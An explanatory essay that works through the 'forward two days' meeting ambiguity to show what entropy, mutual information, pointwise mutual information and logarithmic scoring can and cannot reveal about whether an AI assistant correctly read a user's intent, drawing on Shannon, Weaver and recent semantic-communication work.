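# Can information-theoretic measures tell whether an AI understood what a user meant?

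## What has to match when an AI understands a user, and what can be counted?

Information theory is the mathematical study of uncertainty and how messages reduce it. Claude Shannon founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), written at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the practical concern was getting telegraph, telephone and television signals through noisy equipment. His theory gives exact answers to questions such as how fast a line can transmit without error. He deliberately left meaning out, writing that messages often have meaning but that this is irrelevant to the engineering problem.

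People who make requests of AI systems have nearly the opposite problem. The system almost always receives the exact text of a request, but it may interpret that text differently from how the user meant it and produce something the user didn't want. Whether Shannon's quantities, or newer ones built on them, can detect this kind of failure depends on what we use them to compare, so we need to define the terms first.

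For example, a user might write "move Wednesday's meeting forward two days" to an AI assistant that manages their calendar. Some English speakers mean Monday by this, and others mean Friday.

### The chain from intent to response

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, describe communication as a chain of random variables, meaning quantities that take different values on different occasions with certain probabilities. For a user and an AI the variables are these:

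- M, the intent: what the user wants the AI to take the request to mean (here, Monday or Friday).
- U, the words: the text of the request as the AI receives it.
- C, the context: everything other than the present words that bears on what they mean, such as earlier turns, the user's habits and the situation.
- M̂ (read "M-hat"), the reading: the intent that the AI attributes to the user.
- A, the response: what the AI says or does.

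The chain runs M → U → M̂ → A. Cheng and Cotterell's version stops at the reading, M̂. The response, A, is a separate step here because an assistant can read the user correctly and still act wrongly.

Context affects what the user intends, which words they choose and how the assistant interprets them. A user with a full Friday is unlikely to want the meeting then. A user who has just been discussing Friday with the assistant may write only "move it there". An assistant with information about how this user talks can use it to interpret "forward". Cheng and Cotterell assume that speaker and listener share the same context and that the exchange lasts a single turn. They acknowledge that context often isn't shared in real conversations. The difference in context can be large with an AI, which may have access to the calendar but not to what two colleagues agreed in the corridor.

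### How close the reading has to be

Understanding, in these terms, is a match between M̂ and M. A perfect match is too much to ask, since no listener reconstructs everything a speaker had in mind. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, therefore defines a misunderstanding as a divergence that exceeds a threshold:

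d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here d is a rule for how far apart two meanings are, or how bad it is to mistake one for the other, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold at which the difference begins to matter. A difference crosses that threshold when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. If the user thinks of Wednesday's meeting as "lunch with finance" and the assistant has it down as "budget review", the same calendar entry still moves, so the difference is below τ. Confusing Monday with Friday is well above it. The idea has a precedent in Clark and Brennan, whom Abbaschian cites for the view that people in conversation aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes.

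Under this definition, an ambiguous sentence is not in itself a misunderstanding, because the listener may pick the right sense. An assistant that reads "Friday" correctly but declines because the room is taken has understood the request. A misread request counts as a misunderstanding even if nobody notices it or the user corrects it ten seconds later.

However, Abbaschian's inequality gives only the form of a test. It does not specify d or τ, so someone has to decide for each task which mistakes matter and how much. This is easy for the meeting request because there are only two possible intents, so the condition reduces to M ≠ M̂.

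### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The sum runs over every possible intent m, and p(m) is the probability of m. Suppose half of the users who send the meeting request mean Monday and half mean Friday. Then H(M) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If nine users in ten meant Friday, H(M) would drop to 0.47 bits, and if all of them meant Friday, it would be zero.

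Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the intent that remains, on average, once one knows the words:

H(M|U) = −Σ p(m,u) log₂ p(m|u)

The sum now runs over pairs of an intent and a wording, and p(m|u) is the probability of the intent given the wording. Shannon called H(M|U) the equivocation and described it as the average ambiguity of the received signal. Users who mean Monday and users who mean Friday type the same sentence, so seeing it does not change the probability of either intent, and H(M|U) is still 1 bit.

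Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(M;U) = H(M) − H(M|U)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. For the meeting request, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

The mutual information was zero, even though the sentence plainly carries some information, because the calculation treated the two-day move as given and measured only what the words reveal about direction. Suppose the user is instead equally likely to want Monday, Tuesday, Thursday or Friday, and that users write "forward one day" for Tuesday or Thursday and "forward two days" for Monday or Friday. H(M) is now 2 bits and the words remove one of them, so I(M;U) is 1 bit, although the direction is as uncertain as before. Any figure for mutual information therefore depends on the analyst's list of possible intents.

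Counting how often the receiver gets the message right overstates how much information gets through, and Shannon rejected it as a measure for that reason. Suppose a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second over a line that corrupts one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits a second, but the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The true rate is 919 bits a second, found by subtracting the equivocation of 81 bits instead. If the noise is so bad that the output has nothing to do with the input, half the digits still come out right by chance, as they would if the receiver flipped a coin. Subtracting the errors would then give 500 bits a second, although the line transmits no information.

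Likewise, an assistant that moved every such meeting to Friday would satisfy half its users, but its readings would contain no information about what any of them wanted.

Shannon also gave equivocation a practical meaning by imagining an observer who sees both what was sent and what the receiver recovered, and who can send corrections over a separate line. The equivocation is the smallest capacity that line needs to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. In the meeting example, this is one bit per request, which is the answer to "earlier or later?" An ordinary exchange with an AI has no such observer, and only the user can compare the intent with the outcome.

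### What context can resolve

The missing bit does not have to come from a question. Cheng and Cotterell split the equivocation into a part that context resolves and a part that nothing available resolves:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains given both the words and the context, and I(M;C|U) is the information about the meaning that context adds to the words. If each user always means the same thing by "forward", and the context reveals that habit, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1, so context removes all the uncertainty. If each user follows their own habit only nine times in ten, context supplies 0.53 bits and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

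Psychologists have studied a very similar sentence for decades, and their results give some idea of realistic values. The usual wording, "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days", comes from *Back (or Forward) to the Future* (McGlone and Harding, 1998). *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought* (Boroditsky, Ramscar and Frank, 2001) explains the two answers by two ways of picturing time. People who picture themselves travelling through time take "forward" to be the direction of travel, which gives Friday, while people who picture time coming towards them take it to mean closer, which gives Monday.

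The even split is a slight simplification. Stickles and Lewis (2018), in *Wednesday's Meeting Really Is on Friday*, pooled earlier results and found a baseline preference for Friday. Winter and Duffy (2020), in *Can co-speech gestures alone carry the mental time line?*, give pooled figures of about 54% Friday and 46% Monday for English speakers given no further context. That split has an entropy of 0.995 bits, so one bit is a fair approximation for English. One bit would be a poor approximation for some other languages. Feist and Duffy (2023), in *To each their own*, report that over 80% of Swedish speakers chose Friday, while speakers of Standard German chose Monday up to 95% of the time.

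People's answers also depend on their circumstances. Boroditsky and colleagues found that at San Francisco airport, 76% of people who had just flown in said "Friday", compared with 62% of those about to depart and 51% of those waiting for someone. Feist and Duffy describe a British comparison in which 71% of administrators said "Monday" and 61% of students said "Friday". Medimorec (2021), in *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, asked 208 people in the United States and found that 53% of those who answered on a Monday said "Friday", compared with 71% of those who answered on a Friday.

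These differences are sizeable in percentages but small in bits. By Medimorec's counts, knowing the day of the survey reduces the uncertainty about a person's answer only from 0.97 bits to 0.94. A circumstance can influence interpretation quite reliably and still leave almost all the doubt about an individual case. To settle what a user meant from context, an assistant would need something far more specific, such as that user's past requests or a calendar with only one of the two days free.

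All these studies asked people how they read the sentence, not what they mean when they write it. The psychologists' wording was also an announcement of a change, while the user's is a request for one. If we assume that people use the sentence to mean what they would take it to mean when reading it, an administrator would understand a student's request correctly about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. That assumption is plausible, but the surveys did not test it.

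### Why cleverness cannot replace missing information

A natural hope is that a sufficiently capable AI could extract the intent from the words where a cruder one fails. The data-processing inequality limits that hope. For an AI that sees only the words, it takes the form:

I(M;M̂) ≤ I(M;U)

The reading cannot contain more information about the intent than the words do. Yao Xie's lecture notes for a course at Duke University summarize the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". It holds when the intent M, the words U and the reading M̂ form a Markov chain. Course notes from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, explain this condition, which here means that the intent and the reading are independent once the words are known. An AI that works from the text alone meets the condition because the intent can affect its reading only through the text.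 If I(M;U) = 0, the mutual information between intent and reading is also zero, however good the model is.

Context can raise the ceiling on I(M;M̂) because it also carries information about the intent. The chain then runs from M through U and C together to M̂, and the ceiling becomes I(M;U,C), the information that the words and context together provide about the intent. If the user's habit is perfectly consistent and visible to the assistant, that ceiling is the full bit. The assistant can still fall short of it, since it may have the user's whole history and still book the wrong day.

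All of these quantities are averages over many requests. Abbaschian notes that H(M|M̂), the uncertainty about intents that remains once the readings are known, describes a population of episodes and cannot by itself determine whether a particular episode was a misunderstanding. The averages also don't depend on how sure the AI is. An assistant can be entirely confident that a user means "Friday" when only half the users who send that sentence do.

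### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether communication with an AI worked may be asking whether the user's words were enough to identify the intent, whether the AI recovered that intent, or whether the user was well served. Almost any combination of yes and no answers is possible, as four versions of the meeting request show.

| What happens | Do the words settle the intent? | Does the AI recover it? | Does the user get what they need? |
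|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes "forward two days" and means Friday; the AI guesses Friday and moves the meeting | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user writes "move it to Friday"; the AI books Monday | Yes | No | No |
| The user writes "move it to Friday"; the AI reads this correctly, but the calendar software rejects the change | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user writes "forward two days" and means Friday; the AI books Monday, and it turns out that nobody could have come on Friday | No | No | Yes, by luck |

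H(M|U) and I(M;U) bear on whether the words settle the intent. They describe users and their language, and one could compute them if no AI existed. Whether the AI recovered the intent is a matter of M and M̂, and this is the question about understanding proper. Whether the user was served depends on the response and on circumstances that neither party may know about. (Warren Weaver, Shannon's early interpreter, drew a related distinction between getting the symbols across, conveying the meaning and producing the wanted effect.)

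A measure that addresses one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. A low H(M|U) shows that a competent listener could recover the intent, but it is no evidence that this AI did. The user's satisfaction is better evidence, though it can mislead, as in the last case in the table.

### Where the true intent comes from

Comparing M with M̂ requires knowing M, which nobody can observe directly. Abbaschian accepts only observable evidence of what a speaker meant: an explicit correction, a clarification, what the speaker did next, the structure of the task, an independently established referent, or the speaker's own account. Any of these can fail to show what the speaker meant.

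A user may not have a settled intent. Abbaschian cites findings that people in conversation typically reply within 300 milliseconds of the other speaker's finishing, although planning even a one-word utterance takes at least 600. They must therefore start planning before they have heard everything, and often before they have worked out what they want to say. In eye-tracking experiments by Brown-Schmidt and Konopka, speakers added new elements to sentences they had already begun. Typing removes the time pressure, but users may still not have decided exactly what they want. A user may want the meeting moved off Wednesday without having considered whether it should be earlier or later. The variable M then has no single value, so there is no clear answer to whether the AI matched it.

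Users can also misreport an intent they did have. A user who sees the meeting scheduled for Monday, and finds that Monday suits them, may say they meant Monday all along. Two biases that Abbaschian reviews make self-reports even less reliable. People overestimate how obvious their intentions are to others, and they think they understand things better than they do until someone asks them to explain.

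Users' corrections are probably the best evidence of misunderstanding that ordinary use provides, but people seem to correct machines less often than they correct each other. In a 2016 study that Abbaschian discusses, Corti and Gillespie had participants talk with an artificial agent either through a text interface or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. Participants made fewer attempts to repair misunderstandings over text, and fewer still when they knew that the words came from a machine. The uncorrected replies in a log may therefore include many misreadings that users noticed but let pass, as well as those they never noticed.

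Researchers mostly avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which they already know the intent. Cheng and Cotterell ran their experiments on artificial languages, omitted pronouns in Mandarin and descriptions of colours, where the data include the intended meaning. This lets researchers compare M with M̂, but it replaces a user who may be undecided with one whose intent is fixed in advance.

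## What did Warren Weaver think Shannon's theory could say about meaning?

Shannon left meaning out for a practical reason. Engineers who design a telegraph line don't know which messages people will send, so they have to make it work for every message anyone might choose. They need to know the range of possible messages and how often each one comes up, but not what the messages mean.

Shannon's diagram of a communication system has five parts. An information source selects a message, a transmitter turns the message into a signal, a channel carries the signal, a receiver turns it back into a message, and the message goes to its destination. Noise can corrupt the signal on the way. When a user types a request to an AI, the message is the text. The diagram doesn't include the user's intent, M, which the user has before choosing the text, or the AI's reading, M̂, which the AI forms after the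 text arrives.

### Weaver's three levels

Warren Weaver, director for natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, thought the theory was more useful for understanding meaning than this suggests. He argued this twice in 1949, in the *Scientific American* article *The Mathematics of Communication* and at greater length in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

Weaver sorts the problems of communication into three levels:

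- The technical level concerns how accurately the symbols get from sender to receiver.
- The semantic level concerns how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the meaning the sender intended.
- The effectiveness level concerns how well the received meaning produces the conduct the sender wanted.

Whether M̂ matches M is a question at the semantic level, where Weaver asked for "identity, or satisfactorily close approximation". Abbaschian's threshold is also based on the idea that a close enough match is sufficient.

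Weaver also saw that a receiver's claim to understand is poor evidence that they do. If Mr. Y asks Mr. X "Do you now understand me?", Mr. X may say yes because he has misunderstood the question. In a footnote, Weaver quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley on the horses of Elberfeld, which seemed to have mathematical ability but were reacting to their trainer's head movements. Their owner answered critics by asking the horses whether they could see such small movements, and the horses spelled out "No". An assistant that replies "Understood" to the meeting request gives about equally poor evidence. "I'll move it to Friday" is much more useful, because the user can compare it with what they wanted.

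### What he argued and what he only suggested

Weaver agreed that information in Shannon's sense measures a sender's freedom to choose among messages, not what the messages mean. If a sender is equally likely to transmit the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes", the choice amounts to one bit, which describes the situation rather than either message. But Weaver wrote that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning, even if meaning is irrelevant to the engineering.

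Weaver gave two reasons. The first is that people can interpret and act on only the symbols that reach them, so any limit on accuracy at the technical level also limits the other two levels. The second is a larger claim, that the levels overlap. In the magazine version, he writes that the technical problem overlaps the semantic and effectiveness problems "more than one might suspect". In the longer essay, he concludes that Shannon's theory is "at least to a significant degree" a theory of the other two levels as well, and that the division into three may turn out to be artificial.

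The limit needs little argument. For the overlap, Weaver relies mainly on the theory's generality. Shannon's results do hold for letters, speech, music and pictures, and they underlie cryptography, but this shows only that they apply to many kinds of symbol. Translation is a better test because a translator has to keep the meaning while changing the symbols, and Weaver concedes that the complete story of translation requires meaning as well as information.

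Weaver presented much of the rest as suggestion. He thought it "probably true, by direct analogy" that overloading an audience causes general confusion, as overloading a channel does. He had a "vague feeling" that information and meaning might trade off against each other like paired quantities in quantum theory. He also thought that Markov processes, in which earlier events change the probabilities of later ones, looked promising for studying how context affects meaning. This last idea has held up best, since language models predict each piece of text from what came before it. However, the probability of the next word does not by itself measure how likely it is that the speaker meant a particular thing.

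### The semantic receiver and semantic noise

Weaver's most concrete suggestion was to add two boxes to Shannon's diagram. He expected the diagram to need only "minor additions" to cover the semantic and effectiveness levels.

Weaver placed a "semantic receiver" between the ordinary receiver and the destination. After the ordinary receiver recovers the message, the semantic receiver decodes it again, matching its meaning to what the audience can take in. In the terms used here, this second decoding is the step from U to M̂.

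The other box, "semantic noise", sits between the information source and the transmitter. It represents distortions of meaning that the sender doesn't intend but that affect the listener. Weaver added that a sender might allow for this noise in advance, so that the message and the distortion together produce the desired meaning. For example, a user who has learned that an assistant always takes "forward" to mean earlier could type "back two days" to get Friday.

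That trick works only if the user knows how the assistant reads the word, and Weaver gave no way of finding out. He also gave no formula for either box. Engineers can measure ordinary noise by sending a known signal down a line and comparing it with what comes out. Measuring semantic noise the same way would require knowing both what the sender meant and what the receiver understood, for many messages. Weaver's choice to put the semantic noise box on the sender's side is also debatable, because when an assistant reads "forward" differently from its user, the assistant could equally be to blame.

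### Testing the overlap on a typed request

A typed request to an AI is a good test of Weaver's claims because the technical problem is already solved. Let T be the text the user types and U the text the AI receives. The two are identical, so H(T|U), the uncertainty about T that remains once U is known, is zero.

Suppose users phrase the meeting request in 16 equally common ways, all ambiguous about direction, and that people who mean Monday and people who mean Friday use each phrasing equally often. The text then has an entropy of 4 bits, and on a line without errors all 4 bits arrive. They carry no information about whether the user meant Monday or Friday, so H(M|U) is still 1 bit. The technical measures are also the same whether the AI then picks the right day or the wrong one, so technical success on such a line doesn't show whether the meaning arrived.

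Weaver's limit does survive. For an AI that has only the received text to go on, the data-processing inequality gives:

I(M;M̂) ≤ I(T;U)

Suppose the user dictates the request instead, saying "Tuesday" or "Thursday" equally often, and the speech software confuses the two one time in ten. The transcript then carries only 0.53 bits about a one-bit intent, and no interpreter can recover the rest from it. In the typed case the ceiling is 4 bits, so it doesn't prevent an interpreter from recovering the whole intent.

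Correcting errors in symbols can sometimes require working out what the user meant. English is about half redundant by Weaver's figure, which is why a reader can usually correct a misspelling. But "Tursday" is one letter away from both "Tuesday" and "Thursday", so to correct it, an assistant has to consider what the user is likely to want, perhaps by checking which day is free.

A more generous interpretation of Weaver is that the mathematics carries over even though the technical measurements do not. On that interpretation he was right, since one can apply the formula for mutual information to intents and readings, as Cheng and Cotterell do. However, Shannon starts from a given set of possible messages, and an engineer can check what was sent. At the semantic level, the technical theory doesn't provide the possible intents, their probabilities or the true intent in each case, so someone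 has to supply them.

### What engineers made of the programme

Semantic communication is a branch of communications engineering that addresses Weaver's second level. *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (Gündüz, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes existing systems as ignoring what messages mean and what the exchange is for, and surveys ways of designing for both. The usual motive is to save capacity. In an example from *Semantic Communications* (Maric, 2026), a remote sensor that watches for fires may not need to transmit every detail it records if the receiver can make its decision with less data.

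Semantic communication attracted little attention for decades after Weaver, until deep learning made working systems practical. Xie, Qin and colleagues (2020) presented an influential system, DeepSC, in *Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication Systems*. One neural network encodes the meaning of a sentence, s, and a second prepares the result for a noisy radio channel. Two more networks reverse these steps to recover a sentence, ŝ. Training reduces the difference between s and ŝ while increasing the mutual information between the transmitted and received signals. In simulations, DeepSC did better than conventional systems, especially when the signal was weak.

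Xie and colleagues train this system by comparing the sentence it recovers, ŝ, with the original, s. They do this even though they define semantic noise as interference with interpretation caused by ambiguous words or symbols, which sounds like the meeting problem. A typed request that reaches an AI intact already satisfies ŝ = s, so a system of this kind would have nothing left to improve.

Maric warns that two sentences can score as highly similar even when they differ in a place, a number or a negation. "Move it to Monday" and "move it to Friday", for example, differ by only one word. He adds that the field has no single accepted measure of semantic fidelity and that studies should state whose interpretation they are measuring.

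Most of these systems also depend on engineers training the sender and receiver together. Hüttebräucker, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) explain why in *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*. Each encoder turns data into a list of numbers, and its partner decoder learns what those numbers stand for. A decoder trained with a different encoder expects different numbers for the same data, so it misinterprets the message even when every number arrives correctly. Randomness in training is likely to cause some mismatch even if both encoder-decoder pairs used the same data, design and objective.

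Their remedy is to learn a translation between the two sets of numbers. This requires "semantic pilots", which are the same items of data encoded by both sides, so that an algorithm can find the transformation that brings the two encodings closest together. Two machines can produce such pairs from a public dataset, but a user and an AI cannot, because nobody can export what the user has in mind as a list of numbers to compare with the AI's. The user can give examples in words, such as "when I say forward, I mean later", but the AI has to interpret those too.

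A language model has something in common with its user because it learned from text that people wrote. But that training adjusted only the model, and it fitted the model to writers in general, not to this user.

Gholipour, Schaefer and Fettweis (2026), in *Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling*, come closer to the case of a typed request. They assume a perfect physical channel, so that every misreading comes from a difference in background knowledge. The word "date", for instance, can mean a day, a social meeting or a fruit. In the notation used here, they assume:

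H(M|U) ≥ 0 and H(M|U,C) = 0

The zero follows from their definition of context as enough information to remove all ambiguity. They define it this way, reasoning that a message is clear at least to whoever produced it. A real assistant may have much less context than that, and a message about a meeting day isn't fully clear even to the user who wrote it if they haven't decided between Monday and Friday.

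Their results concern how much meaning can get across reliably when the sender and receiver have different context. If the sender knows things the receiver doesn't, like a mother talking to a small child, the sender has to communicate at a lower rate to be understood. If the receiver knows more, like the mother listening to the child, the rate can be higher. When each side knows something the other doesn't, as is usually the case with a user and an AI, the rate can be higher or lower.

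The proofs still assume that the sender and receiver share a codebook in advance. They assign each meaning a group of long codewords, and the receiver identifies the meaning by searching the codebook. People don't choose their words from a codebook they have agreed on with an AI. Gholipour and colleagues say that a semantic theory comparable to Shannon's "remains elusive".

### A theory built on tokens

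In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), Bo Bai of Huawei proposes a theory designed for language models. He argues that the basic unit should be the token, a word or piece of a word from a model's vocabulary, because tokens, unlike bits, carry meaning. He presents this change as a way to move from Weaver's technical level to the other two.

Bai defines the semantics of a language as a probability distribution over its tokens, and he represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, so that tokens with related meanings have similar vectors. He then treats the language model as a channel from the prompt to the text it generates. His central measure is directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced for channels whose outputs feed back into later inputs. If U is the prompt and A₁, A₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the response, it is:

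Σ I(U; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the prompt reduces uncertainty about the next token, given the tokens already generated. Because the whole prompt comes before the response, the terms add up to the ordinary mutual information between prompt and response, I(U;A).

This theory's variables are the prompt, the model's internal states, the output, the continuation a human would have written and a reward score. The user's intent is not among them. Suppose half of an assistant's users type "forward two days" and half type "cancel the meeting". If the assistant always chooses Monday for "forward" and cancels when asked, I(U;A) is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the assistant always chose Friday instead of Monday, so the two assistants score the same even if everyone who typed "forward" meant Friday.

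Neither the human text nor the reward score in Bai's account of training shows what a particular user meant. Bai describes the first stage of training as finding the smallest flow of directed information that keeps the model's predictions close to what people write. This adapts rate-distortion theory, which concerns how far one can compress a message for a given amount of error. For later training, he replaces closeness to human text with a minimum average reward. The human text reflects what people in general tend to write after a prompt, and the reward score depends only on the prompt and the response. If two users type the same sentence, one meaning Monday and the other Friday, a response that chooses Monday gets the same score for both.

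## Can mutual information be at its maximum while every request is misread?

Bai's measure could not detect a misreading because it does not include the user's intent. I(M;M̂), the mutual information between what users want and how the AI interprets their requests, does include intent, but it can still reach its maximum when the AI misreads every request.

Suppose half of an assistant's users want Wednesday's meeting on Monday and half want it on Friday. The users all write "forward" when they mean Monday and "back" when they mean Friday. The assistant follows the opposite convention, so it reads Friday when a user means Monday and Monday when a user means Friday. Each misreading has probability ½, so the assistant never reads a request correctly.

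One can write mutual information as a sum over pairs of an intent and a reading, which gives the same result as subtracting the conditional entropy:

I(M;M̂) = Σ p(m,m̂) log₂ [p(m,m̂) / (p(m) p(m̂))]

For this assistant, the sum is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The intents have only one bit of entropy, so the mutual information is at its maximum even though the assistant's accuracy is zero.

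### Why the names of the days make no difference

The formula contains the probabilities of the days but not the days themselves. If someone swapped the names "Monday" and "Friday" throughout the assistant's readings, every term would keep its value and the sum would come out the same. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling g:

I(M;g(M̂)) = I(M;M̂)

With four possible days, an assistant might follow any of 24 one-to-one conventions. If users want each day equally often, all 24 give the maximum mutual information of 2 bits. Only one is right every time, and nine are wrong every time.

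A more ordinary example is a date such as "4/7", which means 4 July if the day comes first and 7 April if the month does. A year has 144 dates whose day is 12 or lower. Suppose users mean each of these equally often and always put the day first, while the assistant assumes the month comes first. The assistant correctly reads only the 12 dates whose day and month match, such as 5/5, so its accuracy is 8%. The mutual information is log₂ 144, or about 7.2 bits, which is again the maximum.

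Mutual information doesn't depend on names, which is often useful. Newman, Cantwell and Young (2019) count this as an advantage in *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection*, because two ways of sorting the same objects can be compared without checking that their labels match. If an algorithm divides a social network into the right two groups of friends, it doesn't matter which group it calls 1. But a calendar assistant has to attach the name Monday to the right day.

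Newman and colleagues also point out that the standard measure leaves out the knowledge of which label in one set corresponds to which in the other. Without it, someone who has one set of labels cannot deduce the other, even when the two agree perfectly. In the meeting example, that knowledge is one bit. Shannon's imagined observer, who sends corrections over a separate line, would need to tell the assistant only once to swap the two words. Spread over thousands of requests, one bit is practically nothing, so the equivocation H(M|M̂) is zero, but a user without such an observer still gets the wrong day every time.

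The correction that Newman and colleagues propose does not solve this problem. They subtract an amount for the information needed to specify how often each pair of labels occurs together. For 1,000 requests split evenly between the two days, this lowers the figure from 1 bit to 0.991 bits for both the reversed assistant and a perfect one. The reduction is the same because it depends on how often each label occurs, not on which labels go together.

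The correction was designed for a different failure, which Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) also describe in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. An algorithm that puts every object in its own group gets the maximum score, although its output contains no information about the true groups. Something similar could happen if a tester records each reading as the AI's own paraphrase of the request. If no two paraphrases have the same wording, each occurs with exactly one intent, and the counts give 1 bit even if the paraphrases are nonsense. The correction works well here, reducing the figure for 1,000 requests to about 0.005 bits.

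Mutual information can mislead even when conventions aren't perfectly consistent. An assistant that picks the wrong day nine times in ten has 0.53 bits, the same as one that picks the right day nine times in ten. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that mutual information only puts upper and lower bounds on the accuracy someone could obtain. With 0.53 bits about two equally likely intents, an observer who interpreted the assistant's readings as well as possible would identify between 77% and 90% of the intents. The observer could reach 90% with either assistant by accepting the good one's readings and reversing those of the bad one, whose own accuracy is 10%.

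If an AI always read its users correctly, I(M;M̂) would equal H(M), so any lower value proves that it misreads some requests. A value equal to H(M) proves only that what the user meant could be recovered from the AI's reading, even if every reading is wrong.

### What one exchange can show

Mutual information is also an average over many exchanges, while a user usually wants to know whether the AI understood this request. The natural candidate is pointwise mutual information, which is the quantity inside the sum before averaging:

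pmi(m;m̂) = log₂ [p(m,m̂) / (p(m) p(m̂))]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Church and Hanks used it in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990) to find words that belong together. In their news text, "off" followed "set" more than 64 times as often as chance would predict, which gives a little over 6 bits. A value near zero means the pairing is about as common as chance would predict, and a negative value means it is rarer.

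Suppose a user is equally likely to mean either of two days, and an assistant identifies the right one nine times in ten. Each correct pairing of intended and interpreted day has probability 0.45, so a correct reading gets log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.25) = 0.85 bits. Each incorrect pairing has probability 0.05, so a misreading gets log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = −2.32 bits. The weighted average of these values is the mutual information, 0.53 bits.

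Negative values identify the misreadings here only because misreadings are rare. If the assistant were wrong nine times in ten, a misreading would get 0.85 bits and a correct reading −2.32 bits. With the fully reversed assistant, every misread request gets 1 bit. Pointwise mutual information indicates whether an exchange is typical of this AI and its users, so common misreadings can get positive values.

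Mutual information also requires probabilities that can't be estimated from a single exchange. Church and Hanks ignored word pairs they had seen together five times or fewer, because the measure becomes unstable when counts are small. An unusual request to an AI may occur only once.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they ask how much a nerve response reveals about one stimulus. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* notes that Shannon gave no measure for a single symbol and that others have since proposed four. *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint* points out that infinitely many are possible, and narrows them to one by requiring that the value stay the same under any reversible relabelling of the stimuli and the responses. That is reasonable for a nerve cell, whose responses have no correct labels. A measure of understanding cannot meet this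 requirement, because its value must change when the assistant swaps Monday and Friday.

### Scoring the probability the AI gave to the true intent

The logarithmic score breaks the rule by looking up the AI's own probability for what the user really meant. Let q(m|u) be the probability that the AI gives to intent m after seeing the words u. The score for one exchange is:

log₂ [q(m|u) / p(m)]

Here m is the true intent and p(m) is how common that intent is among users. The score is positive if the AI gave the true intent more probability than its base rate, and negative if it gave less. Suppose the reversed assistant gives a probability of 0.1 to the day the user wants and 0.9 to the other. Every request then scores log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −2.32 bits.

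The average score has an exact relationship to mutual information, which involves the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same intents, the divergence of q from p is:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m) / q(m)]

The divergence D(p‖q) is the average penalty for relying on q when the intents actually follow p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, because ln x is never greater than x − 1. Setting x = q(m)/p(m) and averaging over p gives −D(p‖q) ≤ 0. The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to an intent that occurs.

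To get the relationship, multiply and divide the fraction inside the score by p(m|u), the true probability of the intent given the words. This splits the score in two:

log₂ [q(m|u) / p(m)] = log₂ [p(m|u) / p(m)] − log₂ [p(m|u) / q(m|u)]

Then average both sides over all the pairs of intent and wording that occur. The first term on the right becomes H(M) − H(M|U), which is I(M;U). The second becomes the divergence of the AI's probabilities from the true ones, averaged over wordings:

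E[log₂ q(M|U)/p(M)] = I(M;U) − E[D(p(M|U)‖q(M|U))]

E stands for the average. The AI's score is the information that the users' words contain about their intents, minus a penalty for interpreting those words wrongly. For the reversed assistant, the users' words determine which day they mean, so I(M;U) is 1 bit. The penalty is log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) = 3.32 bits, so the score is again −2.32 bits.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace this identity to earlier work by Barber and Agakov. They use the score as a lower bound to estimate mutual information when they don't know the true conditional probabilities, so they treat the divergence as an error they would like to remove. Someone testing an AI is interested in the divergence itself, because the AI is responsible for that part of the score, while I(M;U) depends on the users.

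The scores below are for an assistant that acts on the day it considers more likely, or tosses a coin if it considers both equally likely.

| AI's probability for the true day | Accuracy | I(M;M̂) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1 bit | −2.32 bits |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1 bit | −5.64 bits |

The score also penalises unjustified confidence, which I(M;M̂) ignores. The original ambiguous request, "forward two days", contains no information about the day, so the best average score is zero, which an assistant gets by giving each day a probability of ½. An assistant that puts 0.9 on Friday scores 0.85 bits on half the requests and −2.32 on the others, an average of −0.74. If it were completely certain of Friday, its average would be minus infinity.

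However, the logarithmic score measures what the AI believes, not which reading it acts on. As Abbaschian notes, a listener can be very unsure and still act on the right meaning, or be nearly certain of the wrong one. With more than two intents, an AI can have a positive average score while misreading every request. Suppose users want each of four days equally often, and the AI always gives the right day a probability of 0.4 and a wrong day 0.6. If it books the day it considers most likely, it is always wrong, but its score is log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) = 0.68 bits.

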